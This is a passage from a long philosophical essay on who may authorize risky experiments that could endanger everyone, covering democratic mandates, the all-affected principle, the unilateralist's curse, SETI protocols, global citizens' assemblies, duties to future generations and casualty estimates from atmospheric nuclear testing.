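It is also unclear who decides whether a system works to someone's advantage. As with compensation, letting each person judge for herself gives everyone a veto, so someone who hates cars could block the road system. If officials or philosophers judge for her, they can tell her that she benefits from a system she would gladly leave. Hansson's rule is easiest to apply when people plainly use what the system provides, as most people use roads. It is harder to apply to a farmer who has never heard of the collider.

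## Democratic authorization and global consultation

Governments regularly expose people to risks those people have refused. They send conscripts to wars the conscripts voted against and build airports near residents who campaigned against the construction. Many people think such decisions can still be legitimate if the government reached them in the right way. On this view, a collective may decide for its members, so a law or a vote can authorize a risk even when some members refuse it.

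The usual defence of democratic authorization is that some policies have to be the same for everyone. If a country's citizens disagree about whether to go to war, they can't each have their own way, but an equal vote at least gives everyone's judgement the same weight. The losers have not consented to the result, but they had the same vote as the winners and can try to reverse it at the next election.

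### What a mandate must contain

Voters can't authorize something nobody has told them about. Americans re-elected Franklin Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing that his government was building an atomic bomb, so his victory gave him no mandate to take even a tiny chance of burning the atmosphere. The officials who authorized RHIC did know about strangelets, but by Kent's account they relied on a review whose reassurance was later withdrawn. CERN's member states signed its founding treaty in 1953, half a century before its physicists studied whether the LHC might destroy the Earth. O'Neill's remark that people consent to an action under a description applies to parliaments too, so a vote for a physics budget does not authorize a danger that nobody mentioned.

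The body that gives the mandate must be able to refuse it, so it must hear from someone other than the applicant and decide before the work is too far along to stop. In the United States, the Department of Energy both owned RHIC and decided whether it was safe enough. Johnson (2016), in *Agencies and Science Experiment Risk*, describes a stark difference between the risks that American agencies tolerate from private companies and those they tolerate from themselves. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act against a company over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, which Johnson contrasts with how the Department of Energy makes decisions about its own conduct.

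Officials' accountability for their decisions is usually the strongest part of a democratic mandate, but voters could not remove a government that had destroyed the Earth. Nor could people who had voted against taking the risk try again to stop it. For a global risk, officials have to be held accountable for smaller failures, before any catastrophe. An official who hides a safety report or ignores a correction to it can lose her job whether or not the experiment turns out to be dangerous.

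### Whose votes

If Americans had held a fully informed referendum on RHIC and 90% had voted yes, a farmer in Peru would have had no more say than if the director of Brookhaven had decided alone. Political theorists call the question of who should be included in a vote the boundary problem. A group can't settle this question by voting, because someone must first decide who may vote.

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, whatever country they live in. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces the idea to Justinian's code of Roman law, which required that "what touches all similarly must be approved by all". The American political scientist Robert Dahl thought it very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw problems with it. Two neighbours might need votes on different matters if schools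 affect one of them and zoning affects the other. People who pay more tax might claim more votes. A Latin American friend had told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should vote in American elections because the results had profound consequences for them.

The philosopher Robert Goodin accepted the conclusion that Dahl found troubling. In an influential 2007 article, he argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. When a region chooses where to build an airport, for example, the decision affects the people near the chosen site. But the choice of site depends on who votes, so the electorate can't be defined as the people the decision turns out to affect. The only consistent course is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. The electorate must extend worldwide because the list of options also depends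 on who draws it up, and a different list might affect almost anyone.

Few people follow him that far. In *Proximity Principle Adieu*, a later chapter, Goodin complains that people like the principle until they learn how many voters it would add. Their reluctance has some justification. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* agrees with Goodin that his is the only coherent reading, but points out that this reading defeats the principle's original purpose of drawing boundaries between electorates. It also argues that the principle can't provide a starting point free of existing institutions. It is also unclear why votes based on people's interests should be equal. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare ways of weighting votes, including a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everybody the same total voting power to spread over decisions as they like. The political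 theorist Mark Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, treats the most common objections as versions of one complaint, that the principle is unworkable. He defends it as a claim about who ought to be included, which leaves open how to organize the voting.

Most of these objections are weak in the case of an experiment that might end the world. Everyone's life is at risk, so nobody needs to work out whom the experiment affects, and weighting makes little difference. The Roman phrase "touches all similarly" describes the risk from a collider better than it describes a tax. The remaining objection is practical, since no institution can hold a world vote. The United Nations General Assembly is a poor substitute because it gives Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, the same vote as India, with about 1.4 billion, and many of its member governments never won a free election.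 Governments can bind themselves by treaty, as some did in 1963 when they agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but a treaty binds only the states that join it.

Other theorists reject the principle and hold that people deserve a say over a government because it can force them to obey. The Peruvian farmer doesn't have to obey American law, so on this view she had no claim to a vote on RHIC. This explains well why only Americans elect Congress. But it seems odd that being subject to parking fines should entitle someone to a say when a risk to her life does not.

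Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire for investigating decisions that seriously affect people who can't influence them. The remedy need not be a vote. A law could require the decision-maker to review the effects on outsiders, or give outsiders a right to speak. Brookhaven could have met either requirement without a world parliament.

### The unilateralist's curse

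Another argument for deciding collectively does not depend on anybody's right to a say. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several actors who could each carry out the same project alone. Each cares only about the common good and goes ahead if it estimates that the project would do more good than harm. A harmful project will then happen if even one actor overestimates its value badly enough, so the outcome depends on whoever has the most optimistic estimate. The name comes from the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is likely to have overestimated the prize.

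Suppose five laboratories could each run a certain experiment, and its true value to the world is −1 on some scale. Each laboratory's estimate is wrong by a random amount, independent of the others and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A laboratory goes ahead by mistake if its error is greater than 1, which has a probability *p* of about 0.16. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

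1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>5</sup> = 1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.58.

If they agreed to a majority vote instead, three of them would have to make the same mistake.

| Laboratories | Chance that at least one goes ahead | Chance that a majority votes to go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 0.7% |

Adding laboratories makes outcomes worse when each may act alone and better when they vote, even though each laboratory is as careful as before.

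The same arithmetic counts against vetoes. If the experiment's true value were +1 and any of the five could block it, there would be a 58% chance that at least one of them would wrongly do so. Bostrom and colleagues count this as the same curse in reverse, and give UN Security Council vetoes as a possible example. Someone who wants everybody's interests to count can therefore use the argument to defend a vote, but not a requirement of unanimous consent.

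Actors who can't hold a vote can still set a higher bar for acting on their own estimates. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the true values of projects cluster around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two actors do best by each going ahead only when their estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only when it exceeds 1. Deferring to the law also works within one country, but in international matters the countries themselves become the independent actors, and the one with the most favorable view of the project is the most likely to allow it. Scientists have sometimes coordinated among themselves, as in 1974, when a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines the following February.

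Bostrom and colleagues suggest a vote among those able to carry out the project, but they recognize that this may skew the result. Some may lack the ability because they thought the project was a bad idea and never prepared for it. A vote among laboratories with colliders, for example, would leave out every country that decided it didn't want one. They also mention a vote among everyone the project would affect, and don't choose between the two.

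The numbers also depend on errors being independent, but experts who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Tegmark and Bostrom found a flaw in the safety case for RHIC that had gone unnoticed for years, and the collider's physicists would probably have made the same mistake in a vote.

The best-known objection is historical. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites an admission by Bostrom and colleagues that much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a little recklessness helped them. They also cite failures, such as Thomas Austin's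 release of a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 for "a spot of hunting". But societies could tolerate mavericks partly because they could survive the mistakes, as Australia did, and that reason doesn't apply to an experiment that might kill everyone.

### Satisfying the public

Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, argued in *Our Final Century* (2003; *Our Final Hour* in America) that nobody should go ahead with an experiment that might conceivably cause doomsday unless the general public, or a representative group of it, is satisfied that the risk is below what they collectively regard as acceptable. A review in Universe Today summarizes the book's message as a call to keep exploring nature while taking extra precautions.

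Rees's proposal would have the public choose the limit on risk and be convinced that the experiment meets it. The British consultations on nuclear risk are a precedent for choosing a limit. Requiring that the public be convinced is a less reliable safeguard, because people can be convinced for bad reasons. People who had read only the first safety review for RHIC, for example, might well have been satisfied. The proposal therefore needs independent critics as well as a public willing to listen. Rees also doesn't specify which public he means. A representative group drawn only from Britain would repeat the boundary problem.

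### Messages to other civilizations

Astronomers who search for signals from other civilizations, a field known as SETI, have rules that call for global consultation before they reply to one. According to *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025), they first formulated principles for responding to a detection in 1989, drafted a supplement about replies in 1995, and presented both to the UN committee on outer space in 2000. The current version, the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026), asks researchers who confirm a signal to tell the public and the UN Secretary-General, and to send no reply until there have been consultations through the United Nations and other broadly representative bodies. In announcing it, the SETI Institute (2026) described a reply as a decision that belongs to all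 of humanity.

The declaration's rule that everyone should decide is almost a pure statement of the all-affected principle, but nobody has worked out the procedure. The academy leaves that to a separate agreement that does not yet exist. The declaration is guidance for scientists and has no legal force. The academy's SETI committee wrote it and approved it by a vote after taking comments from the research community, so a small group of specialists made the rule.

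A footnote excludes the issue people in the field mostly argue about, which is whether to send messages before anyone has detected a signal. Astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope to send a message towards a distant star cluster in 1974, and in 2017 a group called METI International sent messages to a star about 12 light years away. Critics including Stephen Hawking have warned that a more advanced civilization might be dangerous, and in 2015 a group of scientists and others called for a worldwide discussion before anyone transmitted. Defenders answer that radio and television signals have already revealed our presence. That argument is weaker for a powerful beam aimed at one star, because the beam can be detected from much farther away than a stray broadcast.

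Nobody can put a sensible probability on the danger of sending messages to other civilizations. But the situation closely fits the model of Bostrom and colleagues, because several groups can transmit, each may sincerely believe that contact would be good for humanity, and nobody can recall a message. The rules are also uneven, since an astronomer who has heard from another civilization should wait for the United Nations before replying, while one who has heard nothing may transmit to any star. The difference has some justification because a reply goes to a civilization known to exist, but an unsolicited message might be the one that reveals us.

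Wisian and the anthropologist John Traphagan argue in *On SETI, International Law, and Realpolitik* (2020) that listening for aliens is risky too. Governments might compete to monopolize contact, which would be dangerous whatever the aliens were like. If Wisian and Traphagan are right, whichever state controlled the telescope could decide how to respond.

### Asking a sample of the world

Organizers have twice consulted people across the world in some depth, though on climate change rather than on a particular experiment. In September 2009 the Danish Board of Technology ran World Wide Views on Global Warming. About 4,000 people in 38 countries met on the same day, in groups of roughly 100, and voted on the same questions after reading the same material. Local partners chose participants to reflect the variety of each country's population. About nine in ten participants thought it urgent to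 reach a deal at the Copenhagen climate summit that December, but the summit ended without a binding treaty.

The Global Assembly of 2021 was smaller and deliberated in more depth. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly*, the organizers drew 100 points on the globe by lottery, using NASA data on population density, and recruited community organizations near each point to help find members. e-mc2.gr's *Global citizens’ assembly to be chosen for UN climate talks* reports that they planned for 60 of the 100 members to come from Asia and 17 from Africa, for half to be women, and for 70 to earn $10 a day or less. Members received a stipend, translation and technical support. They met online for 68 hours over 11 weeks, and 98 stayed to the end.

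Some members, including workers from India, China and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, read the assembly's declaration at the UN climate summit in Glasgow on 1 November. *Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that it called on governments and people everywhere to cut emissions drastically and limit warming to 1.5°C. But the assembly's sessions continued until 18 December, five weeks after the summit closed. Early assessments found that the assembly had limited impact, partly because it was hard to organize and partly because climate governance is complicated. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) says the organizers wanted to build citizen power independent of institutions. This independence protected members from governments, but it also left governments with no obligation to respond.

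One hundred people is a small number to represent 8 billion. Peru, with about 34 million inhabitants, had roughly a one-in-three chance of getting any of the 100 points. With 1,000 points, which the organizers hope to draw in future, it would almost certainly get at least one. A small sample matters less if members reason together than if organizers only count opinions, but the result on a close question could easily depend on who was drawn.

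The organizers also kept control of the question. According to the Global Assembly's *The Core Assembly process*, the Knowledge and Wisdom Committee chose the question and prepared the information booklet. Hansson's complaint about ready-made proposals applies to some extent here, so a panel on a collider would need the freedom to suggest alternatives.

Both exercises fall well short of authorization. Participants learned a good deal about the subject, but they could not refuse anything, and nobody had to account to them later. The exercises are evidence that an ordinary farmer can take part in a global discussion of a technical subject if somebody pays for her time and translates. An institution that wanted a mandate would have to promise in advance to stop if the panel said no.

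### Would the public judge well?

Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that decisions about extreme risks should go through such assemblies and then to a wider pool of ordinary citizens for approval. They mainly criticize the field that studies existential risk, which they describe as a small group clustered around a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, with much of its money from billionaires. Its members often define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's long-term potential, but what counts as potential depends on one's values, and experts in probability have no special authority to settle that. For example, someone who hopes for a technologically transformed humanity may see slower progress as a danger, while someone else sees it as safety.

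They also argue that democracies make better decisions. They cite work by Lu Hong and Scott Page suggesting that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a less diverse group whose members are individually more accurate. The political theorist Hélène Landemore builds on this work to argue that the many will, on average, choose better than the few. The evidence fits tiny risks less well than some other problems, because the problem-solvers in Hong and Page's model all agree on which of two solutions is better once they see both, whereas people may never agree about a one-in-a-billion danger.

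Cremer and Kemp also argue that voters restrain governments, because they won't tolerate a policy likely to kill many of them. They point out that democracies prevent famines and that people show little support for using nuclear weapons. Yet their own history of the Cold War shows that a frightened democracy can give up this restraint. The United States let the president alone order a nuclear attack and kept information about its weapons secret.

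The standard objection to asking the public is that ordinary people misjudge small probabilities. In *Vox pop is no substitute for scientific expertise* (Times Higher Education), a former member of a committee on nuclear waste complains that a new breed of expert wants to replace science with focus groups and citizens' juries, which have yet to prove their worth. Cremer and Kemp reply that the public is often more cautious than its government, and that experts lament how wary citizens are of nuclear power and genetically modified crops. This answers the worry that people would ignore a catastrophic risk, but it does little to address a physicist's fear that they would ban a harmless collider because of press reports about strangelets.

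Part of the answer is for experts to estimate the probability and the public to decide how much risk is worth running, as Rees's proposal implies. The public can't simply accept the experts' figure, however, because the safety argument behind it may be flawed. A citizens' panel could not have checked the strangelet calculations for RHIC, but it could have asked why Busza's group no longer called its limits comfortable, and whether anyone at Brookhaven had told the government.

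## Future generations, who cannot be asked

A panel drawn from the whole world would still leave out people not yet born, who will far outnumber everyone alive today if humanity lasts. They can't consent, vote or receive payment, and they can't exchange risks with us as drivers do with each other, because nobody living in 2300 can endanger anyone living now.

Each of the main positions offers a substitute for asking future generations. People who think consent matters can ask what later generations would agree to. Those who favour compensation can propose leaving our descendants a fund, or better technology, that at least makes up for the danger. Supporters of democratic authorization can call for trustees to vote or object on behalf of people not yet born. Others prefer limits that no generation may cross, whatever it stands to gain. The German philosopher Hans Jonas, for example, held that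 people should not act in ways that destroy the possibility of future human life.

Hypothetical consent works best where it is obvious what people would agree to. Nobody in 2300 will want radioactive drinking water, but it is much harder to guess whether they would accept a one-in-a-billion risk for the sake of knowing more physics. A limit like Jonas's doesn't require that guess, but if it applies to any possibility, however remote, it rules out the collider and much else. Trustees can at least ask questions and weigh the answers. All three approaches, however, seem to require particular future people whose interests a decision could damage, and Derek Parfit argued that in many cases there are none.

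### The waste and the earthquake

Parfit's *The Further Future* (1983) describes a community choosing between two energy policies. Both are safe for at least two centuries, but one brings a somewhat higher standard of living in the meantime and carries risks for the further future. The community chooses that one, and two centuries later a catastrophe kills and injures thousands. Kumar's *Risking Future Generations* (2018) uses a later version of the example, in which the community buries nuclear waste and an earthquake eventually releases the radiation. The radiation gives people born after the release an incurable disease that has no symptoms until it kills them at about 40.

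It is hard to say that the community harmed these people, because its energy policy affected who was born. Such a policy changes where people work and how they travel, and so who meets whom and when they have children. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of his 1984 book, Parfit argues that anyone conceived more than a month earlier or later would have been a different person, because a different egg and sperm would have met. The differences spread with each generation, and after a century or two nobody in the community would have been born under both policies. He asks readers how many of them would exist if nobody had invented railways and cars.

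So if the community had chosen the safe policy, the earthquake's victims would never have existed, and other people would have lived in their place. If 40 good years are no worse than never existing, the risky policy was not worse for any of the victims. Parfit calls this the non-identity problem.

The problem arises only when a choice affects who is born. Parfit also imagines a technician who causes a similar disaster by neglecting his job. His negligence doesn't affect who is born, so his victims can complain that they would have lived unharmed if he had been more careful. Oddly, it seems that victims can make this complaint against one negligent employee but not against a whole society, because the society's decision has effects wide enough to change who is born.

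### Whether the victims can complain

One reply is that people have a right not to be born into such danger. Parfit answers with a letter to *The Times* from a man whose mother was 14 when he was born. A politician had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, and the man was outraged at the suggestion that it would have been better if he had never existed. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. If told that his mother had violated his right to a good start in life, he could have waived that right. Parfit allows that some victims of a bad policy might not waive theirs, so rights may still provide some objection to it.

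The letter shows a serious weakness in hypothetical consent. A community could defend almost any dangerous policy by saying that its victims would have agreed to it, since otherwise they would never have existed. This defense would fail only if the victims' lives were not worth living.

Parfit himself thinks the problem makes no difference to the strength of the objection. He imagines two medical programmes, each of which would prevent 1,000 children a year from being born with a certain disability. One treats women who are already pregnant, so the same children are born healthy. The other tells women to wait two months before conceiving, so different children are born. Only the first programme cures anybody, but Parfit thinks the two are equally worthwhile. By the same reasoning, burying the waste is just as bad as if the same people would have existed either way. *Climate change, non-identity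 and moral ontology* quotes him as "tempted to suppress the argument" because he worried it might lead people to care less about the remote effects of policies.

On Parfit's view, the objection to the waste no longer belongs to the victims. If it belongs to nobody in particular, nobody can waive it by consenting.

Kumar tries to show that the victims do have a complaint. Using Scanlon's contractualism, he argues that risk always depends on a description of the people exposed to it. A driver who speeds down a residential street puts children at risk without knowing which children live there. The people who choose where to bury the waste know that somebody will live above it one day, and that this person will have reason not to want to die at 40. They must be able to justify the policy to anyone in that position. The victims can blame them for ignoring this requirement, even though they can't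 wholly regret a decision they owe their lives to.

The victims can be glad of how things turned out without accepting how it was done, even though, as a critic can point out, the rule they are asking for would have led to other people living in their place. Kumar's account also supports the case for trustees, since a trustee can speak for whoever will live above the waste without knowing who they are.

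### When nobody is left

Contamination, such as buried waste or the long-lived carbon-14 from nuclear tests, leaves future people who can complain about it. An experiment that destroyed the Earth would kill everyone alive and prevent anyone from living later. It would plainly wrong the people it killed, but philosophers disagree about whether there would be anything else to object to.

The Canadian philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks that, under contractualism, human extinction can be wrong only because of how it affects people who are alive. Scanlon's test counts only objections from the standpoint of somebody whom a principle affects, and people who never exist have no standpoint. The living can object to their own deaths and suffering, and to the dread and despair of knowing that everything is about to end. The loss of later generations, and even of civilization, does not count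 in itself. She concludes that if everyone freely decided not to have children, the resulting extinction would not be wrong. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, had called such a universal refusal the greatest of conceivable crimes.

Frick agrees that preventing happy people from being born is not what makes extinction wrong. In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity has value in its own right, and that the appropriate response to this value is to sustain humanity into the future. This resembles the reason for preserving an old language or a species, and it gives no reason to produce as many people as possible. Finneron-Burns asks in *'Humanity'* (2024) what this valuable thing is. She notes that writers often treat it as a kind of corporate body, separate from the people who belong to it. Without a clear answer, it is hard to know what would have to survive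 for Frick's duty to be met.

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, reply that nothing in either theory rules out claims by possible people. They draw on Parfit's later suggestion that existence can be good for someone without being better for her than never having existed. A possible person's claim might be weaker than a living person's claim to be helped. Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, the result would be modest for a contractualist, for whom many weak claims don't add up to a strong one.

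Parfit, Bostrom and Ord think extinction would be terrible mainly because of the loss of future lives. Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thinks the biggest difference is between the two wars, because the survivors of the first could rebuild, and their descendants might go on living for a very long time. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the first war. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even if humanity never goes extinct, billions of people will die, many of them horribly, but others will survive them.

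The difficulty for this view is identifying a victim. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit concedes that people may doubt whether anything could be bad if it would be bad for no one. He answers with the waste case and similar ones, where most people see something bad although no particular person is worse off. Ord also has an argument that doesn't require counting future lives. According to Slate Star Codex's review of his book *The Precipice*, he thinks we should keep the Earth safe for our descendants to repay our ancestors, who kept it safe for us.

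These views differ on what the living are entitled to decide. Suppose all 8 billion people freely voted, understanding the risk, to run an experiment that might end the world. Finneron-Burns would have little to object to, because everyone with a standpoint would have agreed (setting aside young children). For Frick and Parfit, even a unanimous vote would not be enough, because the voters would be risking something that isn't only theirs.

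### From 8,000 lives to 10 billion

The choice also changes the numbers enormously. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, supposes that the Earth will remain habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time. If each lives for about a century, the number of future lives is

1,000,000,000 × (1,000,000,000 ÷ 100) = 10<sup>16</sup>.

Häggström applies this to his one-in-a-million example:

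0.000001 × 10<sup>16</sup> = 10 billion expected lives lost,

instead of 8,000. For RHIC, the limit from Dar's group would rise from Kent's 120 expected deaths to 200 million. Posner, who only doubled the number of deaths to allow for the future, was counting a very small part of it. If a risk is negligible only when the expected loss is well below one life, the probability of catastrophe would have to be far below 1 in 10<sup>16</sup>.

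Discounting the future, as economists do with money, would shrink these figures. Parfit points out that, at a discount rate of 5% a year, one death next year would count for more than a billion deaths in 500 years. He thinks this is indefensible. If someone shoots an arrow into a distant wood and hits a stranger, the distance is no excuse, and Parfit sees no reason to treat distance in time differently.

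A better reason for doubt is that 10<sup>16</sup> describes how many people there could be, and humanity may not last nearly that long. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates often ignore all the other dangers humanity will face. If there is a 10% chance of extinction in every century, humanity can expect to survive only nine more, and an experiment that ended the world today would destroy a much shorter future. With Bostrom's billion people per century, the results are:

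| Lives counted | Number of lives | Expected loss from a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 8,000 |
| Future people, discounted at 5% a year | 200 million | 200 |
| Future people, with a 10% risk of extinction each century | 9 billion | 9,000 |
| Future people, with a 0.1% risk each century | 1 trillion | 1 million |
| Future people, with no other risk for a billion years | 10<sup>16</sup> | 10 billion |

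The answer changes by a factor of 50 million between the second row and the last, and nobody knows the extinction risk in the year 5000. Oddly, concern for future people should give someone less reason to avoid adding to the danger if they think the world is already very dangerous.

Another reason is that the totals can grow with no obvious limit. Bostrom's larger estimates include space colonies and minds running on computers. Häggström notes that some of them are so large that even a 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of catastrophe would mean trillions of expected deaths. He thinks crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global disaster, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. No one could live by a rule that forbade every risk of that size, because it would forbid crossing a street.

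The same multiplication can also justify taking risks. By Bostrom's figures, cutting the chance of an existential catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point is worth 100 million lives. A laboratory director who convinced himself that an experiment had a tiny chance of saving humanity could claim that its benefit outweighed almost any harm to people alive today. Counting future lives therefore makes it even more important who estimates these tiny probabilities, but it doesn't give that person the right to act on them.

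Häggström now regards future lives as an impractical detour when arguing about AI, because he thinks the people AI threatens are already alive. Many other global risks can also be opposed without counting future lives, since the 8,000 expected deaths among people now alive are already a strong objection. Future lives matter most to the argument when people now alive would accept the risk, or when its effects would begin long after they are dead.

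### Commissioners for the future

A few countries have appointed someone to speak for later generations. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion on them. Parliament did not replace him when his term ended in 2006. Hungary elected a similar ombudsman in 2008, with powers to investigate environmental complaints, but in 2012 it reduced the post to a deputy in the general ombudsman's office. Wales has a commissioner under a 2015 law, who can review what public bodies do and make recommendations. A body that rejects a recommendation must explain why.

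Courts can also let people act as guardians. In 1993 the Supreme Court of the Philippines allowed a group of children to sue over logging licences on behalf of their own generation and those to come. The children were challenging permits for a dangerous activity, and a guardian would need to do something similar to contest an experiment.

None of these offices seems to have had a say over an experiment that might have endangered the world. RHIC started before any of them existed. Hungary belongs to CERN, and the Hungarian ombudsman took office in the year the LHC started up, but CERN had already built the machine, and he had no authority outside Hungary.

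A commissioner with authority over such experiments would claim to represent people who would never live if an experiment ended the world. A commissioner for nuclear waste would not face this problem. Finneron-Burns could say that the commissioner represented no one, whereas Frick could say that she was acting for humanity itself. In practice, her powers would matter more than this question. A veto would let one official block an experiment out of excessive caution, but a power to delay experiments, like the Israeli commissioner's power to delay bills, would have given Brookhaven time to replace its withdrawn safety review. The office would also need protection from the parliament that created it, because future people can't vote against a government that closes it.

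## Atmospheric nuclear testing and how it ended

Colliders may never have put anyone in danger, but atmospheric nuclear tests did. For 35 years, the American, Soviet, British, French and Chinese governments exploded bombs that spread radioactive material over every country on Earth. The physicists at Trinity had worried about a remote chance of burning the atmosphere, but the danger that followed was very small doses of radiation, which would reach everyone alive and people not yet born. The largest tests came after scientists had published estimates of how many people the radiation would harm.

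### How fallout reached everyone

Fallout is the radioactive material that comes down after a nuclear explosion. According to UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016), it was reaching people through air, water and food by 1955, and the UN General Assembly set up a scientific committee, UNSCEAR, to assess the danger. In *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation* (2000), UNSCEAR counted 543 atmospheric tests between 1945 and 1980. Their combined yield was 440 megatons, about 29,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and the 25 largest tests produced two-thirds of it.

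When a bomb explodes near the ground, about half of the radioactive strontium, caesium and iodine comes down close to the site or within a few thousand kilometres downwind, but nearly all of it spreads much further when the bomb explodes high in the air. Large explosions also push debris into the stratosphere, above the weather, where it can stay for a year or more while winds carry it around the world. It then falls on pasture and crops, and people take it in with their food.

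The longest-lasting part of the dose comes from carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon produced when neutrons from the explosion hit nitrogen in the air. Even hydrogen bombs that release little other fallout produce it. Plants absorb it, and people take it in through food. Its half-life is 5,700 years, so it will expose hundreds of generations.

According to UNSCEAR's earlier estimate, the average dose from fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.14 millisieverts (thousandths of a sievert, the unit for radiation's effect on the body), or about 6% of what people receive from natural sources in a year. People near the test sites received far more. According to Makhijani (2022), in *US testing at the Nevada Test Site*, iodine from American tests in Nevada gave 160 million Americans an average thyroid dose of about 0.02 gray (the unit for the energy that radiation deposits in tissue). *Thyroid doses estimated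 for a cohort of people exposed to fallout* (2025) gives an average more than twenty times higher for 3,183 people who lived near the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. They received 0.43 gray on average, and one of them received 13.7 gray.

### Counting the victims

To estimate the harm, scientists add up the doses of everyone exposed, now and in the future, and multiply the total by the risk per sievert. von Hippel (2022), in *The Long-Term Global Health Burden from Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions*, takes UNSCEAR's total for carbon-14, 26 million sieverts, and an American estimate that each sievert carries a 5 to 20% risk of cancer:

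26,000,000 × 0.05 = 1.3 million cases;

26,000,000 × 0.20 = 5.2 million cases.

Other estimates are very different. The Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design his country's hydrogen bomb, calculated in 1958 that the tests so far would seriously harm about 500,000 people. A few months later the American chemist Linus Pauling estimated that carbon-14 would cause 55,000 children to be born with serious defects, along with 170,000 stillbirths and 425,000 deaths of embryos and newborn babies. National Academies (2003), a review of a US government study, reports about 11,000 excess deaths. Casey-Maslen and Østern (2025), in *Is it Safe?*, a study for the charity Norwegian People's Aid, expect at least two million cancer deaths, a quarter of which have already happened.

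| Estimate | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Sakharov, 1958 | Cancers, hereditary diseases and other serious harm worldwide, from 50 megatons of tests | 500,000 |
| Pauling, 1958 | Children born with serious defects because of carbon-14, from 30 megatons | 55,000 |
| US government study | Deaths among Americans | 11,000 |
| von Hippel, 2022 | Cancers from carbon-14 worldwide, from 440 megatons | 1.3–5.2 million |
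| Casey-Maslen and Østern, 2025 | Cancer deaths worldwide from all atmospheric tests | at least 2 million |

Much of the difference comes from what each estimate includes. The American figure covers one country and people who have already lived. UNSCEAR expects people to receive 90% of the carbon-14 dose after 2050, so a total that stops in the present omits most of that dose. Longer-term totals depend on a guess about how many people will be alive thousands of years from now. Sakharov assumed 30 billion, while UNSCEAR assumes 10 billion. About half of cancers are fatal, so cases outnumber deaths. The headline figure of four million deaths in AFP's *'They poisoned us'* (2026) includes deaths from heart disease and other illnesses as well as cancer.

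All the global figures depend on the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, down to the smallest dose. If one sievert gives a person a 10% chance of cancer, a thousandth of a sievert gives her a 1 in 10,000 chance. The expected number of cancers is then the same whether a given total dose is spread over a thousand people or a billion. Scientists have good evidence for higher doses, especially from survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they can't check the assumption at doses as low as those from fallout. Von Hippel says the extra cancers will never be statistically detectable among the enormous number with other causes. If there were a dose below which radiation did no harm, fallout might have killed people only near the test sites.

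UNSCEAR, which supplied the doses for these calculations, advised in 2012 against multiplying very low doses by large populations to predict numbers of victims. The advice is sensible because such predictions are uncertain, but it doesn't show that there were no victims. Most radiation regulators assume that risk is proportional to dose when they set limits, and a government deciding whether to explode a bomb in 1958 had no good reason to assume that doses below some threshold were harmless.

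The two ways of measuring a risk give strikingly different impressions here. Sakharov's figures imply that carbon-14 from the tests up to 1958 would at first harm about 40 people a year in a population of 30 billion. Over a life of 70 years, one person's risk would be

40 × 70 ÷ 30,000,000,000 ≈ 1 in 11 million,

far below the one in a million that many people regard as negligible. Yet the same calculation gives 330,000 victims from carbon-14 alone over the thousands of years it takes to decay. Unlike the expected deaths from a collider, these would be real victims, because fallout harms people separately.

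People alive at the height of testing ran a larger risk. At von Hippel's risk rates, the average dose in 1963 gave each person a 4 to 14 in a million chance of dying of cancer. Across 3.2 billion people, that year's exposure would have caused between 11,000 and 45,000 deaths. So even someone who judges risks by each person's chance of dying could object to the tests if she accepts the usual threshold.

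### What the scientists argued about

Sakharov began his calculation after the head of the Soviet bomb programme asked him in 1957 to write an article denouncing the American "clean bomb", according to the American Institute of Physics's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Edward Teller, who had raised the question of atmospheric ignition fifteen years earlier, was now the leading American advocate of hydrogen bombs. He had helped turn President Eisenhower against a test ban by promising weapons with almost no fallout.

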